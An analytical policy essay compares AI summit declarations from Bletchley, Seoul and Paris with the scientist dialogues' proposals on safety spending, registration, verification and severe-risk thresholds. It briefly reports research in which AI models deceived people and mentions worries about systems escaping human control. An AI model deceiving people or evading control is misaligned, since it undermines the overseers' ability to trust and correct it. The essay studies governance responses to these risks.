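Safety spending must equal half of all other research spending, so the company would have to cut its other research by about 30% if its total research budget stayed the same. To avoid the cut, it would have to raise the total by about 43%. Investors would object to either, and a company that followed the rule would fall behind competitors that didn't. Applying the rule to every company would remove that disadvantage, but only if it covered developers in all the leading countries.

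The result also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If the company in the example relabelled $1.7 billion of this work as safety research, it would comply without changing its research. Neither statement contains the detailed definition an accountant would need to prevent this.

The scientists at Ditchley also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Researchers in other parts of AI would have good reason to object, because if the public budget were fixed, the money would come from their grants.

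### Verification funds and cooperation between rivals

Verification means checking what a developer or government claims about an AI system without having to trust them. The Venice group proposed a series of global funds for research into verification and other areas of AI safety. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, so that no single country controlled the work, and the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

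The scientists listed independent audits, software that logs events, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Researchers have proposed one design in which chips occasionally record a fingerprint of a model while it trains. An inspector later picks a short stretch of the training, has it repeated on a secure computer and checks that the fingerprints match. The inspector learns whether the developer described the training honestly, but doesn't take away a copy of the model.

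The research would cost far more than governments were used to paying. About $11 million was promised for research at the institute network's first meeting, while the developer in the example above would owe $2 billion on its own. Chip makers would have to redesign their products and persuade buyers that the new parts contained no back door for spies. Intelligence agencies would object to inspections near military computers.

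The Venice group also wanted to keep safety separate from strategic competition. Governments could do this by agreeing on a list of topics, such as how to detect deception by a model, that Chinese and American researchers could study together without special permission. They would have to relax some visa rules and export controls. Security officials would reply that safety and capability often overlap, since the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests also makes it more useful.

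The leaders at Seoul moved slightly in the opposite direction. Their Statement of Intent, reprinted by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists promoting "appropriate research security practices" as a possible joint step. Such practices usually include measures to stop foreign rivals from obtaining sensitive work.

### The words "existential risk"

An existential risk threatens to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. A catastrophe can kill millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild, so Bletchley's "catastrophic" is weaker than "existential".

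In the statement CHAI published, the Ditchley group wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They were worried about systems that escape control, but also warned that even AI aligned with people's intentions could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". In Beijing they wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

The scientists never asked governments to adopt the phrase. The Venice statement does not use it and refers instead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". The scientists gave no reason for the change. They may have wanted wording that officials could accept, or the larger group may have disagreed about the term.

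Using the words would cost a government no money, but its citizens might reasonably ask why it still allowed companies to build the technology. People who consider such forecasts speculative would object, as would those who want governments to deal with existing harms first. At Bletchley, some participants suggested that AI's effects on society could be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

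### Why governments left them out

Negotiators haven't explained these omissions in public, so the reasons have to be inferred from the texts and from how governments agreed on them.

Consensus drafting is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. When every delegation has to accept a text, proposals with determined opponents tend to disappear. Even within the EU, officials had to extend the vote on the Paris statement twice, according to the Council of the European Union's notice. But the Seoul Declaration needed the agreement of only ten countries and the EU, all on fairly good terms, and it contains none of the eight items either.

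The summit texts probably omit market-access conditions and cross-border shutdown orders because of concern for sovereignty. Both would let foreigners influence what a government permits at home. In the version of the Bletchley Declaration on the UK government website, the countries twice reserved the right to act according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

Domestic law is a separate obstacle, because a government may support a proposal but lack the power to promise it. The one-third rule would need legislation in most countries, and a minister at a summit can't guarantee that a parliament will pass it. France and Germany could not have offered to close their markets to a country with weak AI rules, since the EU decides trade policy for its members. Commercial confidentiality is a similar obstacle. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold commercially sensitive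 information from the public when the harm to them from disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit for society.

The technical means for verification were missing. The scientists acknowledged this in Venice, writing that future methods "may also allow" states to check each other's claims. Until those methods exist, a government that restrains its own companies can't be sure that a rival is doing the same. This also weakens the case for market conditions, because auditors could read a country's rules but would struggle to check whether its developers obeyed them.

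Some governments also did not share the scientists' view of the danger. This best explains why the summit texts omit the words "existential risk", and it would make any expensive precaution look like poor value. The disagreement continued at the UN's meeting on AI governance in July 2026, where, Tanner and colleagues report, the American representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment".

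Disagreement over details, such as where to set the threshold and whether to cover open models, probably kept registration out of the summit texts. Sovereignty doesn't explain the absence, because a national register needs no foreign inspectors. Nor does missing technology, because the American government was already collecting similar reports.

### Did some of the demands deserve to fail?

Critics can make a good case against several of these demands. The scientists at Ditchley wanted registration to cover the "creation, sale or use" of powerful models, including open-source copies and derivatives. Read literally, this would require a student who runs a downloaded model to register with the government. Officials would receive a huge number of registrations from harmless users and miss the criminals, who would not register.

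The one-third rule measures spending, but what matters is whether models are safe. A company could waste $2 billion on safety research and comply, while another that made a safety breakthrough for $200 million would break the rule. The field might also have been too small to spend so much money well, since Bengio and his co-authors had themselves noted that few AI publications concern safety.

A more general complaint is that the proposals were too vague to adopt. The scientists gave no number for the registration threshold and named no body to audit national rules. Much more detailed legislation can draw the same objection. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements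 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The scientists' statements contain a partial reply. The scientists were proposing a direction for governments, whose lawyers could supply the details. They also wanted methods for testing red lines ready before there was "a meaningful risk" of any system crossing them. In the Venice text published by IDAIS, they answered the charge that rivals would never accept verification by saying that trusted methods had let states make specific agreements before, despite geopolitical tensions. Nuclear arms control is the best-known example, though counting missiles is easier than finding out what a data centre is computing.

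The critics are right to oppose registering every copy and probably right to oppose a fixed one-third share, which would work better as a rough target. Conditions on market access were premature without a standard or a way to check compliance. The case against registering large training runs is much weaker, because only a few companies can afford them and those companies already know how much computing power they use.

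The omission of the verification funds is the hardest to defend, because a government can pay for research without accepting inspections or agreeing that AI threatens human survival. Successful research would also remove one of the main objections to the scientists' more ambitious proposals.

### Registration and other demands in later laws

Registration has come closest to becoming law. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the 10²⁵ threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The duty can therefore begin during a training run, as the Beijing group wanted. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duty has applied since August 2025. Between those dates, all the EU's member states endorsed the Paris statement, which doesn't mention registration.

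New York will require developers to register from 1 January 2027 under its RAISE Act, the final version of the law that Hochul had criticised. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The duty applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, if their group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It can also cover companies based elsewhere that develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

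New York State's registration rules, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, cover less than the scientists wanted. A developer must give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but it doesn't have to list its models or training runs. The new state office can ask for more information, and the developers share the cost of running it. A company that fails to file may have to pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Other penalties in the Act can be much larger.

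The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also matches a less prominent request from Ditchley, that developers share their risk assessments with the authorities. Every three months, large developers must normally send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about a powerful model before its release, which they could not do from a list of company addresses.

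There is little reason to credit the dialogues with either law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Ditchley. In New York, legislators pointed to the safety frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily, and the final Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The scientists may have helped make registration a familiar idea, but governments also commonly use registers for cars, medicines and companies.

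The other demands have made less progress. The EU restricts access to its market, but it judges the product by European rules and doesn't audit the laws of the developer's country. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to switch off their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hochul has since raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" in New York (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Trump revoked the order on which Biden's reporting rules for training runs and computing clusters were based. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum share of research spending for safety.

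New York's register may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

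## The Paris statement and what it left out

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments turned down the scientists' most ambitious demands but still wrote about dangerous capabilities, testing and severe risk. In Paris they left out these subjects too. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has about 800 words in six numbered paragraphs and is mostly about spreading AI's benefits more widely.

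### What the six paragraphs cover

In the first paragraph, governments linked AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on issues such as poverty, health and climate. They also wrote that their practical work would focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". Open models suit a statement about access because anyone can download them, and a ministry or small company can run one on its own computers and adapt it to a local language without depending on a foreign supplier. The governments did not mention that nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, although the phrase about national frameworks leaves each country free to restrict such models.

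In the second paragraph, governments stressed "the need and urgency" to narrow inequality and to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

Paragraph 3, the longest, lists six priorities and some initiatives to support them, none of which restricts what a company may build. The priorities are wider access; AI that is open, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good jobs; sustainability; and coordination in international governance. Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) had launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared resources such as data, computing power and training. This is the most definite item in the statement because particular countries had already acted, though the statement gives no budget. Governments also welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency,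 to study AI's energy use, and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study how AI changes work.

In paragraph 4 of the Paris statement, governments called for a "global reflection" on AI governance. Its list of topics begins with safety and also includes innovation, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The governments also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel on AI. In the last paragraph they listed later meetings, including a summit in Kigali and an ethics forum in Thailand, but did not assign any of them a task on severe risk.

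### Paragraph 5 and the scientists' ideas

Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety in three sentences. Governments first argued that countries will only get the economic benefits of AI if they advance trust and safety. They then commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false or misleading content, and to continue work on transparency.

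The word "risks" occurs only there. The word "safety" occurs four times, twice in praise of the earlier summits. Frontier AI, severe-risk thresholds, safety institutes, model evaluation and loss of control do not appear.

The leaders at Seoul had also used the verb "note" for the same company promises, which were then at most a day old. By the Paris summit, the companies' deadline for publishing safety frameworks had arrived, and governments could have written that some companies had met it and others had not.

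The table applies the uptake scale to the ideas with the best grades in the earlier government texts.

| Idea | Best earlier grade | Paris grade | Nearest Paris wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers behind the red lines (weapons, replication, deception) | 2 | 0 | None |
| Thresholds for severe risk | 3 | 0 | None |
| Outside evaluation | 2 | 0 | "audit", in a list of fields for public-interest projects |
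| Proof of safety by the developer | 1 | 0 | AI should be "safe" |
| Incident monitoring | 2 | 0 | None |
| A network for safety research | 3 | 1 | "international cooperation on AI safety" |
| An international scientific assessment | 4 | 3 | Reaffirmed commitment to the UN panel |

Every grade fell for the Paris statement. The statement lists "audit", between "openness and transparency" and "compute", among the areas where the new platform will fund or support projects. The word has no connection there with testing the most capable models, though a generous reader could raise the grade for outside evaluation to 1 because of it.

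The scientific assessment is the only idea that kept a high grade, but its 3 is less impressive than it looks. Governments repeated a promise they had made at the UN five months earlier, set no date for it, and did not mention the safety report that many of them had commissioned at Bletchley.

In Paris, governments commended both earlier summits and so arguably left the earlier texts in place, but they did nothing to advance them. A 0 for Paris does not mean that governments withdrew what they had agreed before.

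### The missing proposals on severe risk

The Seoul ministers had hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such proposals, although most of the countries that made the Seoul promise signed it. Before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed the full draft and pointed out that it also had no plan for producing such proposals later.

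Governments might have produced them in another form, for example through the working group on AI governance that met for seven months before the summit. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, describes the work as an attempt to map the "fields and needs" of AI governance. The map included safety frameworks, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines. Such a map does not set a threshold for severe risk, though it can show that nobody has set one.

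The companies' own safety frameworks are a closer substitute, because many of them contain thresholds and the ministers had planned to work with companies. But governments did not combine these thresholds into a common proposal, and the frameworks barely came up at the summit. None of the companies that had published one presented it there, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the participating organisations held hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks in hotels around Paris.

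Transformer, CSIS and Ó hÉigeartaigh all compared Paris with the earlier summits, and none reports a government proposal on thresholds, though governments may have exchanged drafts in private. The EU's code of practice, the nearest later equivalent, came five months after the summit. The ministers at Seoul missed the only date they had set themselves on severe risk, but they broke no firm promise because they had written only of an "ambition".

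### How governments drafted the statement

EU documents cover the last weeks of drafting. The information about the steps involving the EU comes from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The European Commission tells the Council that it intends to endorse the summit's statements |
| 2 December 2024 | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
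| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | Member states discuss drafts and may send written comments |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the leaked draft |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission submits a final version, revised after the comments |
| 6 February 2025 | The member states finish voting |
| 11 February 2025 | The Élysée releases the adopted text |

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the final statement "identical" to the leaked draft. This is very nearly right. The adopted text replaces "XX countries" with "over 100 countries" and adds footnotes, one of which names the founders of the public-interest platform. The wording of paragraph 5 did not change.

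A third version of the statement differs slightly from the leaked draft and the adopted text. In paragraph 4 of those two, governments "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums on AI governance. The copy sent to EU delegations on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), instead has "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The covering note mentions only a small change to the title since the previous copy, so the member states had presumably voted for the sentence about mapping. Either the sentence was added after 30 January and later removed, or two versions were circulating at once. Some governments may not have wanted to endorse the map, which would fit with Singh and Verdier issuing their statement on the mapping work as co-chairs,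 but no source gives the reason for the difference.

The comparison rules out a late fight over safety wording in Paris. Negotiators softened the Bletchley text in the last two weeks, but the Paris text already had nothing on severe risk by 30 January, twelve days before the summit ended.

Earlier drafts may have contained more on safety. The news service MLex reported that even a modest mention of it "ended up watered down". If so, this must have happened before 30 January. A page reposting the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) quotes an opening of the declaration in which governments aim "to close all digital divides", whereas in the adopted text they aim only to "bridge" them. The quoted wording may come from an older draft, but it doesn't concern safety. The drafts of 14 and 21 January, which could show whether safety language was weakened, are not public.

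### French views and American conditions

The French organisers had little interest in catastrophic risk. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Nobody had observed an AI catastrophe, but researchers had already published tests in which AI models deceived people, and governments including France's had agreed at Seoul that such behaviour could pose severe risks.

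The organisers used similar language in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, promising to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". In context, this was mostly about showing the public how people already use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh heard a harsher version in the opening address, where delegates were told they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He also writes that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

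France also wanted to attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of it for French AI around the time of the summit. A statement about AI systems escaping human control would have been awkward alongside that announcement.

US pressure is the other possible explanation. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the Americans had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. A second newspaper report, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, gives a different list, in which the Americans wanted to remove the language on inclusive and sustainable AI and on "international frameworks".

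If the first report is accurate, the Americans did not get two of their three conditions. Governments kept the passages on energy and the environment, and they mentioned the UN's General Assembly, its digital compact and its scientific panel. The statement omits the phrase "existential risk", but so did every earlier summit text. A ban on that phrase would not have stopped anyone from writing about severe risks, thresholds or testing.

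The timing also counts against an American explanation. President Trump took office on 20 January, six days after EU member states first discussed a draft and ten days before the date on the leaked draft. His officials could have made their demands in those ten days, but the French would probably not have put "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title if they had been drafting to please Washington. Transformer predicted from the draft that such words would make the Americans unlikely to sign.

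The text may also be weak because so many countries had to agree on it. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that large groups tend to settle on the "smallest common denominator" (Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*). This may explain why governments set no thresholds, but not why they could not repeat something from the Bletchley Declaration, which China, Brazil, India and many other Paris signatories had already accepted.

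The French organisers' own priorities are therefore the best explanation on the available evidence, because the organisers led the work on the text and doubted the danger.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no exact reason for refusing, according to Davies. Politico, cited in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, reported that the obstacle was the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. This matches the newspaper account of what the Americans had tried to remove.

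Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit on its second day, too late to affect the text, but his speech is good evidence of what his government wanted (transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also said that American technology would remain the "gold standard", that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs rather than replace people. Above all, he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that restrictions would unfairly help established companies. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection.

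The Paris statement contains no regulation, so the speech is hard to read as an objection to particular clauses. It does make fairly clear that in February 2025 the United States would have been even less likely to sign a text with thresholds, audits or duties for developers.

By contrast, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

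This criticism seems fair. The statement is vague about governance and omits the risk of terrorists using AI to make weapons, which the Seoul ministers had treated as severe. The restriction to civilian uses of AI doesn't explain the omission, because it applied at Seoul too.

This may not have been the whole explanation. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quoted a person close to the government who called the wording "too restrictive". Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Herbie Bradley, a former employee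 of the UK's safety institute, had told Transformer the week before that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. Britain may have both wanted to stay close to Washington and had a sincere complaint about security, and nothing published shows which mattered more. No account of the negotiations describes Britain asking for a stronger passage on security and failing to get it.

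France reacted to the refusals by playing down the value of the declaration, according to heise online.

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 61. The official list that the Élysée released on 11 February has 73 entries. They cover 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice, and 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face. The Élysée said that more countries might sign, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia and leaves out most of the organisations, for a total of 60 signatories. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", possibly because Estonia was counted twice. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Some are missing from the list, but that does not show that they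 refused.

### A lost chance or a better agenda

Several well-known critics thought governments had wasted the summit. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Stuart Russell, one of the convenors of the scientist dialogues, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Tegmark told Davies afterwards that the weakness of the text had "led countries not to sign". That is consistent with Britain's stated reason for not signing, but not with anything known about the American reason.

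In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The first of his three complaints was that governments had neglected the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips. China would have been very unlikely to sign a statement saying this, and the scientists in Venice had wanted to keep safety separate from this kind of competition. Amodei also wanted governments to make companies' safety plans transparent by law and to help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous AI. The dialogue scientists had asked for similar things. His third complaint was that governments were doing too little to prepare for AI's effects on workers, though the Paris statement did cover that subject.

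Others welcomed the change of subject. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, praised the "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and especially work. It took seriously Vance's point that large companies often call for safety rules that would keep smaller competitors out. It also approved of the statement's encouraging cooperation while leaving countries free to regulate differently. An article published by eTrade for all called the summit a success for moving the debate on from Bletchley's concern with risk. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, criticised much of the event but thought that the environmental impact of AI had permanently entered international politics.

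Tasioulas and colleagues still considered the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. They suggested that Britain had refused to sign partly because it wanted to align itself with the United States and partly because it preferred less precautionary rules than the EU's.

There is a good case for the broader agenda. AI already affects jobs, electricity use and people's rights, and countries that build no frontier models have more to gain from discussing access than from discussing how to test those models. But the Paris text could also have kept a paragraph on thresholds beside those on energy and work. At Seoul, ministers had covered severe risk, innovation and inclusivity in one statement.

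The statement also covers little of what its supporters wanted. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told Davies that it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Claire Fernandez, who heads the digital rights group EDRi, told MLex that the summit had "completely ignored the local and global harms of AI". Galissaire doubted that the signatories even agreed on what "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant. She had more hope for the energy observatory, which Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, described to Transformer as an "important step forward". Moës also called the public-interest platform "promising", but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

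## What Paris shows about the dialogues' influence

By February 2025 the scientists had met at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, yet governments in Paris dropped nearly every idea that the dialogues shared with the earlier summit texts. A sceptic could turn this into an argument:

1. If the dialogues had durably moved governments, the scientists' ideas would have survived a change of host.
2. When France took over as host, the ideas did not survive.
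3. So the matches at Bletchley and Seoul reflected what the hosts of those summits wanted.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the dialogues had no lasting effect on governments. To reach the conclusion about hosts, the sceptic must also rule out other explanations for the earlier matches, such as influence that later faded or papers that both scientists and officials had read.

### Would persuaded governments have kept the ideas?

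A government can take a risk seriously and still sign a text that omits it, because the host prepares the draft and a delegation has to use up time and goodwill to add a paragraph. A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) warned that later hosts might lack the AI safety expertise that had helped the early summits. Its 30 authors included Bengio, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who had all signed dialogue statements, and Henry de Zoete, who had negotiated for Britain. The paper proposed that a committee of leading AI countries set the agenda on advanced AI, but hosts would still "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables".

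A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, namely that if the dialogues had convinced many governments, at least one would have tried to keep some wording on severe risk. Twenty-one of the countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement also signed the Paris statement, and the EU members among them could comment on several drafts. No published account describes any of them asking for such wording. One may have asked in private and failed, but a widely shared conviction would probably have left some public evidence.

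An idea that has persuaded a prime minister may also lose its influence when he leaves office, unless a law or an institution depends on it by then. Britain changed its government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a leading role in governing AI safety and then describes a recent shift in its policy.

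### What survived outside the main hall

The dialogues' ideas did not survive in the text adopted in Paris. But governments also left out things that the British had promoted without any published request from the dialogues, including the safety institutes and the scientific report. The French organisers replaced most of the British programme, regardless of who had first thought of each part. This is good evidence that the host controlled the agenda in 2025, but it doesn't show who had influenced the British in 2023.

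The dialogues' ideas were easy to find at the side events in Paris. CSIS counted around 100 of these events over about ten days, some of them on frontier AI and loss of human control, and described Bengio as "omnipresent" at them. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Many of the same people were in the city for both programmes, so the programmes differed largely because different people had chosen the subjects.

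### Four objections

The dialogues may have had an influence that faded. Opinion about AI safety changed quickly in this period. In 2024 CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that Bletchley had left safety "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern", and within a year governments had almost dropped safety from the Paris text. The Paris text therefore cannot rule out a temporary influence, but the case for one rests on thin evidence from 2023 and 2024.

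A second possibility is that the new American administration changed what other governments could hope to agree on. But France had chosen a broad agenda well before the November 2024 election. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, written after the May 2024 meeting, already refers to the "five tracks" of the French summit. Torchio lists the summit's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The change in Washington may still have discouraged other countries from asking for more, since an agreement on frontier AI is worth much less without the country that has most of the leading developers.

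Some safety work had moved to the scientific report and the institute network, and supporters of the summits could also reply that this left the Paris statement free for other subjects. But governments could easily have included a sentence welcoming the report or the network, and neither Bengio's team nor the institutes took over the job of proposing thresholds for severe risk. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the Seoul leaders had not defined specific goals for the network.

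The strongest objection to the argument is that dialogues can have influence that doesn't show in a communiqué. Guest and colleagues, whose guide for organisers appeared just before Bletchley, hoped that dialogues would spread understanding of the risks and serve as a "stepping stone" to deeper cooperation. They compared the participants to the international networks of experts who had helped to promote nuclear arms control. They did not suggest judging success by the wording of summit declarations. They also expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than American participants would have to theirs. If so, Chinese institutions are a better place to look first for influence than a text that dozens of countries negotiated.

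### The Chinese network that launched beside the summit

The Paris summit provides evidence of the dialogues' influence. At an official side event, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao, hosted the launch. Both men had signed dialogue statements.

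The association handed out a document at the launch with six proposals, and parts of it closely resemble the dialogue statements.

| Dialogue statements | Association's document, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Red lines that no AI system should cross (Beijing) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| Early-warning thresholds (Venice) | "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
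| "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | The ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |

The phrase about dangerous models is the strongest evidence of influence because few people would write it independently, the scientists' wording came first, and the route from the scientists to the document is known. The match is closer in the Chinese version, which uses the ordinary word for "distribution" where the English has "proliferation". No summit text matches the scientists' wording this well. The document also refers to "various consensuses formed within the scientific community".

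But Yao and Xue helped write the dialogue statements, and they or their colleagues probably helped write this document too. The resemblance may show only that the signatories brought their own ideas to a new organisation. It would be evidence of influence on the government if the government backed the document, but whether it did is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who joined the Venice dialogue, wrote that the association had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish what form the support took. They found no dedicated staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. They think Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

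The same researchers see signs that the group may be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These systems resemble the emergency planning the scientists had proposed in Venice, but governments use the same terms for floods and epidemics, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

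Singer and colleagues also give the summits part of the credit. They say the invitation to Bletchley helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy, and that the new British and American institutes gave Chinese experts a model to copy. Even here, where the case for their influence is strongest, the dialogues were one influence among several.

### The red lines and the missing Chinese signature

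The organisers of the dialogues wanted to bring Chinese and Western scientists together so that their governments might follow. Of the government texts, the Seoul Ministerial Statement comes closest to the wording of the Beijing red lines, but China did not sign it. China signed the general texts at Bletchley and Paris, which contain much less about the dangers the red lines cover, or nothing at all.

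Published sources do not establish China's reasons, but it may have objected to the setting more than the content. Singer and colleagues say China has traditionally preferred the United Nations as a forum, and the leaders' texts from the day before had come from a group of ten countries that excluded it. The hosts may also not have tried very hard, since British officials had already planned part of the Bletchley summit for "like-minded" countries only. Or the Chinese government may not yet have shared its scientists' concern. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, the Communist Party adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant.

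The Seoul text is poor evidence that the dialogues had brought the two sides closer. At most, scientists meeting in Beijing supplied some wording to Western governments and their partners. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* argued that China's part in the Bletchley Declaration had established "a common language" for discussing shared interests, but that language was very general. By the Paris summit, nine months after Seoul, the positions had partly reversed. A body with some Chinese government support was asking for red lines, while the United States, which had signed the Seoul text, no longer wanted to talk about AI safety.

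Agreement among the scientists also had limits. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* described "a testy exchange" between Fu Ying and Bengio during the summit. In a newspaper article that week, Fu defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find problems in them more easily, while Bengio has warned that publishing very capable models could lead to catastrophe. The dialogue statements had required participants to agree on dangers, which is easier than agreeing on a policy that would deprive Chinese developers of their main way of distributing models.

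### Three accounts of the earlier matches

Three accounts could explain why the Bletchley and Seoul texts resemble the scientists' statements.

In the best version of the argument that the dialogues shaped the summit texts, British officials learned from them that eminent Chinese scientists also feared losing control of AI. That knowledge would have let the officials invite China with more confidence and defend words like "catastrophic" against delegations that thought them alarmist. This kind of influence doesn't depend on copied phrases, and most of it would have happened in private conversations, so the public record would contain little of it.

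On the common-source account, scientists and officials belonged to one fairly small circle that read the same papers from METR and Anthropic, consulted the same experts and sat on the same advisory boards. Their documents would look alike even if neither group had seen the other's work.

On the host account, the host governments chose the subject, the guests and the first draft. Scientists were useful because they gave authority and vocabulary to plans the hosts already had, as when Rishi Sunak quoted their warning about extinction.

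Each account leads to different expectations.

| Summit | Influence account | Common-source account | Host account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | The draft moves towards the scientists' view after Ditchley | Similar worries in different words | The text follows the aims that Britain published in September 2023 |
| Seoul | Rare phrases from Beijing appear, and China is readier to sign | Shared technical terms that are older than both documents | British aims continue beside new themes from the co-host |
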